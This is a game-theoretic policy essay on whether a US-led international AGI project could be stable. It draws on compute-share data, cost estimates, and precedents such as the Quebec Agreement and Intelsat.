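The American lead in computing power is larger than the lead in models. The Taiwanese journalist 何 (2026), in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, reported Epoch AI's estimate that the US has acquired 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022, and 78% of what was added in the first half of 2026. China has about 18% of the chips but about 10% of the computing power, because it relies more on weaker chips. Epoch AI bases these estimates largely on customs records.

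The US share is smaller by other measures. *China's share of global computing capacity likely to reach 30% by 2030* (Li, 2026) reports that the Chinese engineer Wu Hequan put the shares at 46% for the US and 21% for China. He was talking about computing capacity in general, which is broader than AI chips.

The other democracies have far less computing power than the US. In October 2025, the G7 countries without the US had the equivalent of 79,000 Nvidia H100 chips, compared with 231,000 for China and 1,079,000 for the US, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's (2025) blueprint for joint development by countries other than the US and China. These counts must be far from complete, since Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the world total at 17.1 million. But if they miss a similar share in each country, the rest of the G7 had about 7% as much computing power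 as the US.

Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* projects little change in this. Its projected shares for 2031 are about 15% for China, 5% for Europe and 11% for the remaining countries outside the US, which would leave the US with about 69%.

Spending is also very uneven. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle will probably spend more than $700 billion on capital investment in 2026, according to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026). Much of this is for AI, but it also covers the cost of serving customers, most of which a project aimed only at building AGI could avoid.

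### What the US buys from others

One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI. Brookings reports that the US technology industry also gets supplies from Europe, Japan and South Korea, including lithography machines (which print the circuits on chips), optics, wafers and high-bandwidth memory.

The US therefore has a strong solo option only as long as these suppliers keep selling. They now sell without any share of control over American AI. A joint project would make the supply more secure, but the US already gets most of the supply's benefit, which v(L) includes.

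If the suppliers stopped selling, v(L) could be much lower. If this reduced the leader's chance of being first from 90% to 60%, the value of its solo option in the example would fall from 80 to 56. The effect would probably be gradual, because chipmakers could keep using their existing machines as long as they could maintain them.

The value of a coalition between the US and one partner also depends on whether suppliers keep selling to the US. While trade continues, a partnership with the Netherlands alone adds little, since the US can already buy chips made with Dutch machines. If all the suppliers stopped selling, winning back the Netherlands alone might still add little, because the US would also need Taiwanese factories and Korean memory. The suppliers would then resemble the clan members in the clan games described earlier, and each could demand a large share. Countries that offer mainly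 money, researchers or sites for data centres are easier to replace.

The eight other founders in MacAskill's group could withhold machines, materials and memory, but the group doesn't include Taiwan, the most important supplier, which makes the chips.

### Could the followers build their own?

Anton Leicht, who studies AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, estimates in *The Moonshot* (2026) that it would cost a group of democracies roughly $500 billion over four years to build a frontier model without the US.

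| Item | Cost in billions of dollars |
| --- | --- |
| About 3 million advanced chips, with secure data centres | 275–300 |
| Subsidies and payments to keep voters and industries on side | 80 |
| Staff | 65 |
| Buying existing AI companies | 25 |
| Renting computing power and taking over public supercomputers | 25 |
| Electricity and grid improvements | 13 |
| Access to foreign AI agents | 3 |

Leicht warns that his chip figures could be off by a lot, but he is fairly confident of the order of magnitude. His project would cost about $125 billion a year in total, less than a fifth of what the five American companies are spending in 2026. It can be cheaper because it would have few customers to serve at first. He thinks it might deploy a frontier model within about two years of its launch if all went well.

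Chips are the main difficulty, because the project would have to buy them from American companies and the US government could block the sale. Leicht proposes a "coercion shield", in which members threaten to withhold lithography machines, raw materials and possibly memory chips if the US stops selling them chips. They would ask only that the trade continue, and he thinks the US might agree if it doesn't take their project seriously. He still considers this a very risky bet.

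Leicht expects the EU, Canada and Australia to be the most likely members. He doubts that the UK, Japan or South Korea would reliably join, because they depend on American security guarantees. The US could also offer data centres and exemptions from export controls to get a single member to leave. The same move breaks up the three-way deal in the one-partner game.

However, the high cost could make a larger agreement more stable, because the instability in the four-state threshold game came from rival projects that any two followers could run. Leicht argues that no single country could pay for a frontier project and that a cheaper version would be pointless. But his list of likely members leaves out three rich countries, so at least some members may be replaceable.

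He concludes that none of this will happen, because governments won't stake their finances on such a speculative technology. In a reply titled *The Future's Not Set*, guywj praises the essay but worries that it could inadvertently become a case for doing nothing.

Actual plans in 2026 are much smaller:

- In July, the European Commission invited bids for up to seven AI "gigafactories". They would get up to €10 billion of public money, and the Commission hopes to attract at least €20 billion more from investors.
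- Japan's Noetra project, which is developing models for robots and industry, plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia chips. This is under 1% of the number in Leicht's project, although Noetra's chips are a newer type.
- South Korea is funding competing groups of companies to develop national models. It produced eight of the models that Epoch AI classed as notable in 2025, compared with 59 from the US and 35 from China.

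Brookings, which describes all three, doubts that middle powers can match American spending. It recommends that they focus on industrial AI and on services such as hospitals and power grids, where buyers care who controls the system. Even that would probably cost several hundred billion dollars, while the most plausible European and national sources could provide only tens of billions.

Other analysts also discourage the followers from building frontier AI. Leicht and Ball (2026), in *The Race Worth Winning*, think middle powers can compete in using frontier AI. Späth (2026), in *The Great AI Game*, expects most states to get models good enough for their strategic needs without building their own, as long as open models keep catching up with the best ones within months. A newsletter post from Forethought advises middle powers against developing frontier AI and suggests that access to other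 countries' models might be enough to keep them economically relevant. Much of the value could go to the owners of the factories, expertise and customer relationships that AI needs, most of which are outside the US.

The followers may therefore do reasonably well without a joint project, but only while someone sells them access. In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone until the government lifted the controls. If the US can cut off access at short notice, how well the followers can do alone depends on American policy as well as their own resources.

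### MacAskill's reasons for the US to join

In his Forethought plan, MacAskill gives the US both incentives to join and threats to fear if it doesn't. They affect different worths.

| Reason to join | What it changes |
| --- | --- |
| Partners share the cost | Mainly who pays |
| Foreign researchers contribute more willingly | Raises v(N) |
| The best American researchers are more willing to work for a government project and accept strict security | Raises v(N) |
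| Chip supplies become more secure and factories expand | Raises v(N) |
| Other members check any one actor's power | Raises v(N) if members value this |
| Suppliers threaten to withhold equipment, or governments to withhold researchers | Lowers v(L) through the chance of being first |
| Partners threaten to close their markets to American AI | Lowers v(L) through the size of the gain |
| Some countries threaten cyberattacks, strikes or war | Lowers v(L) through the chance of sabotage |
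| Suppliers threaten to sell to China instead | Lowers v(L) and improves the followers' alternative |
| Other democracies threaten to build their own AGI | Lowers v(L) and raises the followers' joint worth |

Cost-sharing is a weaker argument for a joint project than it looks. Every dollar the US saves is a dollar its partners pay, so the total doesn't change unless the extra money buys something the US wouldn't have bought alone. MacAskill does want the project to fund training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen.

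The first three threats make agreement easier because they reduce what the leader needs. If closed markets cut the prize in the example from 120 to 100, the leader's solo option would fall from 80 to about 66. Threatening to build a rival is more complicated, because followers who could build one would also need more to stay in the joint project. With the joint project worth 96.5 and the solo option worth 80, the three states would do better apart if the followers' alternative were worth more than 16.5. That limit would be higher if the rival also reduced the value of the leader's solo option.

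Whether the threats count depends on what the leader expects others to do after a walkout. Under the gamma assumption, a supplier that profits from American orders would keep filling them. MacAskill accepts that many of the threats seem unlikely today, but he thinks governments would behave differently if they believed AGI was close and feared losing all power to whoever built it. He also argues that the threats might not need to be very credible, because the US would give up relatively little control under his plan.

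He considers two situations. In the first, American leaders expect AI to matter about as much as electricity or the internet. In the second, they take seriously the possibility of an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself. He thinks the first is more likely but that a joint project has a better chance in the second. Saving money matters more in the first, while extreme threats are more plausible in the second. But the second also makes going alone look more rewarding, so a stronger fear of AGI could raise or lower v(L).

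### The case for going alone

The main American argument for going alone is that the US already has the lead and can extend it. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expects the US share of global computing power to rise from about 60% in 2025 to 80% by 2028, according to IANS's *US to hold 80 pc of global computing power* (2026). His 2025 figure is lower than Epoch AI's estimates, but both show a large American majority.

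The AI company Anthropic argues in *2028* (2026) that tighter export controls and action against distillation could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months over China. It expects the advantage to compound, since developers with more computing power can run more experiments and use better models to build the next ones.

Anthropic also argues that a large lead would be safer, because in a close race companies might skip precautions and governments might avoid regulation for fear of falling behind. It also thinks a larger lead would give the US more influence over AI safety in China. If Anthropic is right, a larger lead raises both w and q, and the leader needs partners less for either purpose. However, Anthropic would benefit from many of the policies it recommends, and ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* calls its position dogmatic. A lead also makes AGI safer only if the leader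 uses the extra time for precautions, which it may not do.

Anthropic credits the lead in chips to companies in Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and the Netherlands as well as the US, and it wants democracies to stay ahead together. But it doesn't propose giving allied governments shared control of American AI. The US might get much of what it needs from allies through trade and looser agreements.

One such agreement already exists. Pax Silica, a US-led initiative to secure AI supply chains, has 24 signatories, including Japan, South Korea and the EU. In August, Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter telling countries that they couldn't combine Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with America's. It isn't clear whether the department sent the letter. Brookings notes that the wording is broad enough to cover a project by middle powers. If the US enforced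 such a rule, it would keep its suppliers and make an alternative harder for them to organise.

A joint project also means slower decisions and weaker secrecy, which the US avoids by going alone. A government that thinks it is about to win may not accept these drawbacks for a modest improvement in its chances.

### Which of the inequalities hold?

If we treat MacAskill's equity shares as shares of the total payoff, one inequality seems to be violated. The US would get 52%, so it would do better alone unless the joint project were worth at least 1.92 times its solo option. In the example, the US would get about 50 (52% of 96.5) from the joint project, but 80 alone. However, the plan could be worth more to the US than its equity share, because the US would also have a majority of the votes and half of the data centres, and much of the gain from AGI might never pass through the project's accounts.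 If it isn't worth enough, the US would need a larger share or a side payment. That would rule out only this division of the payoff, and the core could still contain others.

The followers' inequalities look easier to satisfy. Their joint alternative is expensive, exposed to American pressure and, in Leicht's view, unlikely to happen, so a fairly small share might be enough to keep them in the project as a group. They might need a larger share if they could credibly turn to China.

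The conditions for the leader paired with one follower are harder to judge. If the US could get nearly everything it wanted through a separate deal with the UK or Japan, the others could claim very little. An indispensable chip supplier could claim more, but only if it would really stop selling.

The largest unknown is whether the project would produce enough to cover both v(L), the value the leader could get alone, and what the followers need. In the example, if the followers need 6 and everything else is unchanged, the joint project would have to raise the chance of avoiding ruin from 80% to at least 85.5%. We can't tell whether it would from figures on chips, spending and model performance, so two governments that agree on all of these figures could still disagree about whether any stable division exists.

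## Does the agreement survive as the leader gets closer to AGI?

An agreement that satisfies every group of states at signing can later stop satisfying the leader. By then the followers may have contributed most of what they had to offer, and the leader may be able to finish alone. Followers that foresee this will want early payment or some way to stop the leader from taking over the project.

### A deal that the leader outgrows

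Suppose a joint project makes 100 in each of two stages, one before AGI and one after, and a deal splits each 100 into 80 for the leader and 10 for each of two followers.

| Coalition | Worth before AGI | Worth after AGI | Receives in each stage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The leader | 60 | 95 | 80 |
| One follower | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| The leader and one follower | 70 | 97 | 90 |
| The two followers | 4 | 4 | 20 |
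| All three | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Before AGI, the deal is in the core, where the leader can receive anything from 60 to 96. After AGI, the leader must receive between 95 and 96, so the deal is no longer in the core.

A leader that looks ahead will still sign, because it gets 160 from the deal over the two stages and would get 60 + 95 = 155 by going alone from the start. But once it has its first 80, it can make 95 alone in the second stage instead of taking another 80. It probably wouldn't have to leave to get that much, because the three states make 100 together and 99 apart. It could ask for 95, and the followers would do better to agree than to let it leave, even though each would get 2.5 instead of 10.

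Suppose each follower also has to invest 12 at the start, which the table leaves out. If the deal holds, a follower gets 20 over the two stages and ends up with 8, twice the 4 it could make alone. If the leader takes 95 in the second stage, the follower gets 12.5 and ends up with 0.5. Followers that expect this won't invest, so the leader will get 155 instead of 160 because it can't make a promise that the others believe. Economists call this a hold-up problem.

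The leader loses more from failing to reach a deal if its solo option grows only because of what the followers contribute. Going alone from the start would then give it 60 in each stage, or 120 in total, which is 40 less than it would get with a deal. The followers would also have much more bargaining power before they invested, but after they had invested, the leader would be just as tempted to demand 95.

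### Which promises can the states rely on?

*Core concepts for Dynamic TU Games* (Kranich, Perea and Peters, 2005) defines three cores for a series of TU games (games in which players can make side payments) that the players know in advance. The cores differ in when a group can leave and what it can promise its own members.

| Core | When a group can leave | 80 in both stages | 65, then 95 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
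| Classical | Only at the start | In the core | In the core |
| Strong sequential | At any stage, but it can't return | Not in the core | In the core |
| Weak sequential | At any stage, if no smaller group would later break up its plan | Not in the core | In the core |

The last column shows a second deal, in which the leader gets 65 before AGI and 95 after. The followers get 17.5 each before AGI and 2.5 each after. All three states get the same totals as under the original deal, but the leader no longer has a reason to leave halfway through.

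In this example, paying the followers early doesn't reduce the most they can get. Under the classical core they could get at most 45 between them, and they can still get 45 if the leader pays 40 of it in the first stage. A real project may not have the money, because before AGI it would probably spend far more than it earned. The leader would then have to pay the followers out of other income. The leader also can't give the followers a say over AGI before it exists.

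The classical core assumes that every promise about the future is binding. *Cooperation Under Incomplete Contracting* (Habis and Herings, 2009) studies economies in which people can make only some binding commitments, so it uses the classical core only as a benchmark. The paper finds that the strong sequential core is typically empty when there is a single good and nobody can make binding promises about later periods.

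*A Note on The Weak Sequential Core of Dynamic TU Games* (Habis and Herings, 2010) gives an example that helps explain why. Alone, player 1 can make 0.9 in the first period and nothing in the second, and the reverse is true for player 2. Together they make 1 in each period, and both prefer a steady income.

The players would like to split the total of 1 equally in each period, but player 2 would leave in the second period to make 0.9 alone, so player 1 can count on at most 0.1 in that period. The strong sequential core is empty because the players can reject any plan they would keep by proposing an equal split, even though they wouldn't stick to it. Such objections don't count in the weak sequential core, which contains a plan that gives player 1 0.9 and then 0.1, and player 2 0.1 and then 0.9. Both do better under this plan than they would alone, though not as well as under an equal split.

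(Habis and Herings used the example to correct the original definition of the weak sequential core. If a smaller group's plan is to count against an objection, that plan must also be one that nobody would later break up.)

Kranich, Perea and Peters give general conditions for the classical core to be non-empty, but they give such conditions for the weak sequential core only when there are two players. Their model also fixes in advance what each coalition is worth at each stage, so it can't represent followers whose contributions strengthen the leader.

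*On the Core of Dynamic Cooperative Games* (Lehrer and Scarsini, 2012) studies games in which what each coalition can obtain at one stage depends on what the players received earlier. In its example, firms need part of their earnings to maintain their technology, so a firm that receives more today is more productive tomorrow. A leader could likewise spend its share of an AGI project on its own data centres. If half of its first-stage share went into its later solo option, giving it 65 instead of 80 in the first stage would reduce that option from 95 to 87.5. This reduction would be a second benefit of paying the followers early.

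Lehrer and Scarsini also assume that a group that leaves never comes back. This seems reasonable for a leader that walks out shortly before AGI.

### Transfers that the states recalculate

The Chander–Tulkens transfers cover a single period. *Transfers to sustain dynamic core-theoretic cooperation in international stock pollutant control* (Germain, Toint and colleagues, 2003) extends them to pollution that builds up over time, such as carbon dioxide. In its model, countries negotiate again in every period, whereas in an earlier extension they negotiated once and kept to the deal until the end.

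The method starts with the last period, in which the countries use the ordinary formula, and works backwards. In the period before, they know that everyone will benefit from cooperating in the last period, so each asks what it would gain by refusing to cooperate now and cooperating afterwards. The transfers make up for any such gain. Repeating this for each earlier period gives a full series of agreements.

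Each country's share of the cost again depends on its marginal harm, but harm now includes the future. If S is the stock of pollution, country i's share is

Fᵢ′(S) / (sum of Fⱼ′(S) over all countries), where Fᵢ(S) = Dᵢ(S) + βWᵢ(S).

Here Dᵢ is the damage to country i in this period, Wᵢ is its total cost from the next period on, and β is the weight it gives to the future. Germain and colleagues prove that the resulting division is in the gamma-core in every period if damage is linear. They prove the same for nonlinear damage if future costs rise at an increasing rate as pollution builds up, and if any coalition that left would spend at least as much on cutting emissions as its members would if nobody cooperated in that period.

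The method is tested on a climate model with three regions. In the first decade, China would lose about $13 billion by cooperating without transfers. It receives $17 billion, with $10 billion from the industrialised countries and $7 billion from the rest of the world. After 2060, the rest of the world switches from paying to receiving. It would receive $44 billion in total under a single binding deal, but it pays $20 billion under the recalculated one. The test is fairly easy because only China needs transfers, and no pair of regions would gain by leaving even without them.

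The recalculated transfers require very little commitment, because countries exchange payments for emissions cuts within each period and don't have to trust promises about the next one. But Germain and colleagues assume that a group that stops cooperating will start again in the following period, because cooperation will be in its interest again by then. They don't resolve what happens if a country does leave.

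We can apply the same idea to the two-stage project by giving each state what it could make alone in each stage plus a third of the gain from cooperating.

| | Leader | Each follower |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before AGI | 72 | 14 |
| After AGI | 95.3 | 2.3 |
| Total | 167.3 | 16.3 |

Recalculating the transfers satisfies every group in both stages, but gives the leader more as the leader gets stronger and leaves less for the followers. A follower gets 16.3 over the two stages, compared with 20 under the original deal. If it has to invest 12 first, it ends up with 4.3, barely more than the 4 it could make alone.

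### Britain and the atomic bomb

Britain was the follower in a joint atomic project with the US, which became a problem for it after the Second World War. Roosevelt and Churchill approved the terms of the project on 19 August 1943 (Atomic Archive, *Quebec Agreement*, 1943). The two countries pooled their scientists and resources, while the US bore most of the cost of the large plants. Neither would use the bomb against the other, or against anyone else without the other's consent. But the US president would decide Britain's share of any industrial benefits after the war, and the exchange of information about building plants would depend on ad hoc arrangements.

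A State Department memorandum by Arneson, in *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, describes what followed. In September 1944, Roosevelt and Churchill agreed to continue full collaboration after Japan's defeat unless both countries decided to end it. In November 1945, the American, British and Canadian leaders signed a memorandum calling for "full and effective cooperation". Britain then asked for help with plants to produce plutonium. President Truman replied that the phrase covered only basic science.

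Prime Minister Attlee objected that Britain had given up atomic projects at home during the war and was now entitled to American help with its own programme. He also complained that the Americans were happy to cooperate on raw materials, where the US benefited, but were much less willing to cooperate where Britain would benefit.

The U.S. Congress's *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, known as the McMahon Act, postponed sharing even industrial information until there were enforceable safeguards against its destructive use. A speaker in the House of Lords debate in Parallel Parliament's *UK-US Co-operation on Using Atomic Energy for Mutual Defence* (2024) said the Act banned the US from sharing its nuclear knowledge.

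Britain still had uranium ore that the US needed. From July 1946 the two countries split new ore equally, and Britain built up much more than it could use while the US ran short. The US reopened negotiations in late 1947. Under an agreement of January 1948, it got most of the available ore and agreed to exchange information with Britain in nine areas, as far as American law allowed. Arneson concedes that the US then shared less than Britain wanted. The new agreement also replaced the Quebec Agreement, so Britain lost its veto over American use of the bomb.

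Congress first loosened the law in *Public Law 235* (1951), which allowed the US to give other countries some restricted data. Much broader cooperation resumed when the US–UK Mutual Defense Agreement came into force in August 1958, after Britain had tested its own atomic and hydrogen bombs. The U.S. Department of Energy's *The U.S.-U.K. Mutual Defense Agreement* (2024) calls it the most comprehensive agreement of its kind that the US has. The two governments have amended it ten times, and the 2024 amendment removed the end date for transfers of nuclear material and equipment, according to IPFM's *The United States and the United Kingdom amend the Mutual Defense Agreement* (2024).

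The cut-off fits the two-stage example quite well. By 1945, British scientists had already made their wartime contribution and the US had the plants. But other things had changed besides the leader's stronger solo option. The war that had motivated the Quebec Agreement was over, the US hoped for international control of atomic energy through the United Nations, and American officials worried about helping to build reactors in a country so exposed to attack. Congress may not have known about the promise either. According to an encyclopedia article, *United States Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, Senator McMahon told Churchill in 1952 that there would have been no Act if the senators had seen the Quebec Agreement. An AGI treaty that Congress had ratified would be less exposed to this problem.

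The uranium negotiations are better evidence about bargaining power. The US resumed talks when it needed surplus ore that Britain hadn't yet handed over. Once Britain gave up the ore, the US offered it only limited cooperation for another ten years. Followers in an AGI project may not have ten years to build their own system.

### Intelsat and a shrinking lead

The US expected its lead in satellites to shrink when it set up Intelsat, the organisation on which MacAskill's plan is modelled. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes how the US founded it with European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia in 1964. The US had the technology and money to build a satellite system by itself. The Europeans had considered a rival system but found they couldn't build one.

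| | Interim agreements, 1964 | Definitive agreements, 1973 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US share of votes | 60.1% at first, never below 50.5% | At most 40% |
| Manager | COMSAT, an American company | Intelsat itself, after a transition until 1979 |
| Separate regional systems | Not allowed | Allowed, under a set procedure |

Fourteen kinds of important decision needed 12.5% of the votes in addition to those of the US. For some of these, the requirement fell to 8.5% after 60 days without agreement. Canada, Japan and Australia together held exactly 8.5%, so the Europeans couldn't block those decisions indefinitely.

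Everyone expected the US to become less dominant. The Europeans accepted American control at first in exchange for a promise to renegotiate later, when they expected to be in a stronger position. The US tried to make the interim period last as long as possible, but it still accepted a much smaller share in 1973. A leader has little reason to break such a promise when its prospects of going it alone are getting worse.

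With AGI, the same schedule could work against the followers. MacAskill's interim treaty could run for up to five years after AGI, when the US might be in its strongest position to proceed alone. The followers have some protection, because amendments need two-thirds of the votes and the US has 52%. But the US could block any new terms it disliked, and the draft has no rule for what happens if members can't agree. Forethought accepts that the US may be less willing to trade early control for later concessions if its dominance is growing.

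Intelsat's partners also kept contributing after they joined. A global network needed ground stations in their countries, which the US couldn't build without their permission. The US would depend on its partners in an AGI project in a similar way as long as the project needed new chips from abroad. Forethought points out that this dependence could end if the US developed its own chip industry or already owned enough chips to build AGI.

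The comparison with Intelsat is weak in other ways too. The US wanted Intelsat partly to win over developing countries during the Cold War, and it could hardly have done that by imposing a system on them. Militaries built separate satellite systems for their secret communications, whereas AGI would probably be useful to them in almost everything they do. On the other hand, if an AGI project produced much more value than satellites did, even a small share could be attractive.

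### Could the followers lock the leader in?

MacAskill's Forethought plan calls for half of the computing power to be outside the US, shared kill switches, and an encrypted model divided among the founders. These safeguards are all ways to lower v(L) in the second stage.

Suppose a leader that tries to take over makes 95 if it succeeds and 60 if it fails. If it succeeds with probability p, it expects

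60(1 − p) + 95p = 60 + 35p.

The original deal gives the leader 80, so the leader will keep to it if p, the probability that a takeover succeeds, is below about 57%. The safeguards therefore don't need to be perfect, but they also have to work against the leader and a follower acting together. If that pair gets 97 after a successful takeover and 70 after a failed one, it will keep to the deal if p is below about 74%.

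Who can unlock the model is therefore very important. Under the plan, any six of the nine founders can unlock it. If the unlocked model is the only thing of value and nobody can build another, this rule determines the core.

| Who can unlock the model | Who is indispensable | Core |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any six founders | Nobody | Empty |
| The US and any five others | The US | The US takes everything |
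| All nine founders together | Everyone | Any division |

Under MacAskill's rule, six of the eight other founders could unlock the model without the US, and they would have half of the computing power. The US could block the decision in a formal vote, but unlocking the model depends on how many founders agree, not how many votes they hold. The US would probably insist on being one of the six. Any single follower would then be replaceable and gain little bargaining power from the lock. Requiring all nine founders would protect each of them, but would also let any one of them hold up the project.

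(The prize in the table is all or nothing. In a real project, a group that couldn't unlock the model would still have something, which would make the results less extreme.)

#### Would the leader accept this?

The leader has a reason to accept safeguards if the followers won't contribute without them. When each follower has to invest 12, safeguards that hold raise the leader's total payoff from 155 to 160, a gain so small that slower decisions or false alarms could easily cancel it. If the leader's growth depends on the followers' contributions, the gain is 40 instead of 5, and the leader should be willing to give up a lot of control.

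The US can currently buy most of what it needs from the other founders without giving them any control, so the smaller gain seems more realistic. The US might still accept because it would keep most of the control, or because some Americans want foreign partners to be able to restrain their own government.

#### Would it hold?

Dividing the model prevents a takeover only if the leader can't train another. Under the plan, the project would hire companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind to develop AGI. These are all American or American-owned, and their staff would know how to train the model again. The US would also still have half of the project's computing power. Dividing the model might therefore only delay a takeover, which would still be useful if the followers could respond in time, for example by cutting off chip supplies.

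Kill switches have a different weakness, which is that a follower may not want to use one. Suppose the leader takes over in the second stage and offers each follower 2.5. A follower that shuts down the project gets only the 2 it can make alone, so it does better by accepting. Under the gamma assumption, the switch then has no effect on v(L). A follower's threat to use the switch is more believable if it expects the leader's AGI to leave it powerless, because the follower then has little to lose.

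The leader would also control the buildings that house half the switches. It could try to disconnect them before the others noticed, or move its work to a data centre without a switch. The switches in other countries would be safer from the US, but the governments there could try to disconnect them too.

If any founder could use a switch alone, the project would also be exposed to mistakes and blackmail. If each of nine founders had an independent 1% chance per year of shutting it down by mistake, the chance of at least one such shutdown in a year would be about 9%. Requiring several founders to act together would reduce that risk, but the leader could then keep the project running by buying off a few of them.

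The followers could combine these safeguards with control over something the leader needs repeatedly, as the United States needed British uranium. The Netherlands, for example, could supply chipmaking machines and maintenance year by year instead of committing everything at the start. Britain's experience suggests that followers shouldn't trade such an advantage for a promise of later cooperation. But this protection lasts only as long as the leader needs the next delivery, and an AGI that could design and run chip factories might remove that need.

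## What can be done when the core is empty?

States can still reach an agreement when the core is empty, but some group could always do better by leaving. The agreement will probably last only if leaving has serious drawbacks, an outsider pays the members to stay, or some members give up the right to make separate deals. The states could also settle for a smaller project.

The one-partner game is a useful test of these remedies. The leader can make 80 alone and each follower 2. The leader and either follower can make 97, the two followers can make 15, and all three can make 100. The amounts the three pairs can make add up to 209, which is 9 more than twice what all three can make together, and each remedy has to make up for that excess.

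### What happens without a remedy

In *Experimental Tests of Core Theory and the Coase Theorem*, Aivazian, Callen and McCracken (2009) had people bargain in games with and without a core. When the core was empty, people reached inefficient agreements more often and their bargaining cycled more often, especially if the ownership rules were unclear.

An agreement might still last if every threat to leave can be answered. Suppose the leader gets 88 and A and B get 6 each, and the leader threatens to drop A and work with B alone. The leader could offer B up to 9 without losing anything, but A could match that offer to form a pair with B instead, so the threat gives the leader no advantage over A. If the division were (86, 7, 7), the leader could offer B up to 11 and A only up to 8, so A could not match the leader's best offer.

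The bargaining set contains the divisions in which every threat of this kind can be answered. Stéphane Airiau's lecture notes explain that it always contains at least one division if the joint project makes enough to give every player what it could make alone. In this example it includes (88, 6, 6), so negotiators might settle on that division. However, the leader and B would still gain 3 by leaving together, and A's ability to make B a similar offer may not stop them.

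### Making it costly to leave

Suppose any group that leaves loses an amount ε. A division is then stable if

x(S) ≥ v(S) − ε for every coalition S smaller than the grand coalition.

The divisions that pass form the ε-core, which goes back to Shapley and Shubik's *Quasi-Cores in a Monetary Economy with Nonconvex Preferences* (1966). The least core is the ε-core for the smallest ε at which at least one division passes.

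In the one-partner game, an exit cost of ε reduces the total the three pairs need to stay from 209 to 209 − 3ε. They receive 200 in total, so ε has to be at least 3. At exactly 3, the only stable division gives the leader 88 and the other two states 6 each, and every pair gets 3 less than it could make by leaving, before the exit cost. A larger exit cost allows more divisions; at 5, the leader can get anything from 84 to 90.

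It also matters who has to pay.

| Who pays an exit cost | Smallest cost that works | Only stable division at that cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any group that leaves | 3 | (88, 6, 6) |
| Only the leader and a follower that leaves with it | 4.5 | (85, 7.5, 7.5) |
| Only the two followers, if they leave together | 9 | (94, 3, 3) |

A state therefore does best when penalties apply to deals that exclude it. The leader gets 94 if it can punish the followers for uniting, but only 85 if the followers can punish it for making a separate deal with one of them.

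#### Trade penalties

Trade restrictions are the most obvious way to penalize a state for leaving an AGI project. Under MacAskill's Forethought plan, countries that aren't in good standing would face them. But the plan's draft treaty makes enforcement a major decision, so the US could use its 52% of the votes to block any penalty against itself.

The others could impose penalties without a vote, but they might have little power to do so. If the leader and A leave together, only B is left to punish them, and by leaving they have shown that they can do without B.

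Current American policy is closer to the last row of the table. The State Department's draft letter was addressed to 35 countries that had signed a US statement on AI in June. According to China Economic Review's *US to tell partners to pick side in AI race* (2026), the letter warns them that they will be excluded from the US-led coalition if they also join the rival Chinese organisation that Xi Jinping launched in July. Kazakhstan had already joined both. The policy would penalise followers for working with China, but it wouldn't stop the US from dropping one of them.

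#### Deposits

The states could instead put up money in advance and lose it if they leave. Coase suggested something similar for the laundry and the two polluters. Each polluter that started up again would pay the laundry $10,000 per period, and the laundry would pay $20,000 to whichever polluter it excluded from a deal. These penalties are much larger than necessary. With the right division of profits, a penalty of about $667 for each pair that left would have been enough.

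In the one-partner game, a deposit of 1.5 from each state would be enough, since two states that left together would lose 3. If that money went to the state left behind, it would also serve as insurance. B would have 5 if the others left, nearly as much as the 6 it would get in the joint project.

Pooled funding could work as a deposit if states forfeited their investment when they left. Under MacAskill's plan, founders invest in proportion to their equity, so the US would have the most to lose. But half of the data centres would be on American soil, and the US might keep them if it left. A leader that expected to build AGI soon might also consider its deposit a small loss. Each state would have to deposit 1.5% of the project's value, which could still be more than governments are willing to risk if that value includes most of the gains from AGI.

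#### Reputation and the cost of negotiating

States that break agreements may find it harder to make new ones. *The empty core in the Coase theorem* (Guzzini and Palestrini, 2009) adds this kind of penalty to the debate between Coase and his critics. It has the same effect as an exit cost, because a state faces it only when it switches from one deal to another.

Negotiation costs are different because states also incur them when they set up the joint project. Robson (2012), in *Transaction Costs can Encourage Coasean Bargaining*, argues that such costs can help three parties agree. For example, if every agreement cost 9 to negotiate, whether between two states or three, (85, 3, 3) would be stable. But negotiation would use up 9 of the 16 the states gain by cooperating, and each would get 3 less than under (88, 6, 6).

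Negotiation costs widen the gap if they rise steeply with the number of members, as Aivazian and Callen pointed out in a later reply to Coase. If a deal between two states cost 1 and a deal among all three cost 3, the gap of 9 would grow to 12. This case seems more realistic for an AGI treaty, because each new member brings its own demands about security and control.

### Paying the members to stay

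An outsider could pay the members a bonus only if they all stay. *The Cost of Stability in Coalitional Games* (Bachrach, Elkind and colleagues, 2009) defines the cost of stability as the smallest bonus that would satisfy every coalition. It is the difference between v(N) and the smallest total budget that satisfies them all.

As we saw earlier, that budget is 104.5 for the one-partner game, so the cost of stability is 4.5. The bonus is larger than the exit cost of 3 because it must give every pair its full worth, while an exit cost reduces what the pairs can make by leaving.

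If ε is the smallest exit cost that works in a game with n players, a bonus of n × ε is always enough, because it gives each player an extra ε. Here that would be 9, twice what is needed. Games that need the same bonus can also need very different exit costs. Strass describes two games that both need a bonus of 8 when there are nine players, but one needs an exit cost of 4 and the other needs less than 1.

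Bachrach and colleagues also prove that the cost of stability in a superadditive game is at most (√n − 1) × v(N). For nine founders, that is twice what the project makes. Their formula for voting games gives a more specific figure for MacAskill's rule that any six of the nine founders can unlock the model. If the unlocked model is the only thing of value, each founder needs a sixth of its value, so the nine together need one and a half times its value, and the bonus would have to supply the extra half.

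#### Who would pay?

The members can't provide the bonus themselves. If they put 4.5 into a fund and later paid it back to themselves, they would still have only 100 to divide. Such a fund could still work as a deposit.

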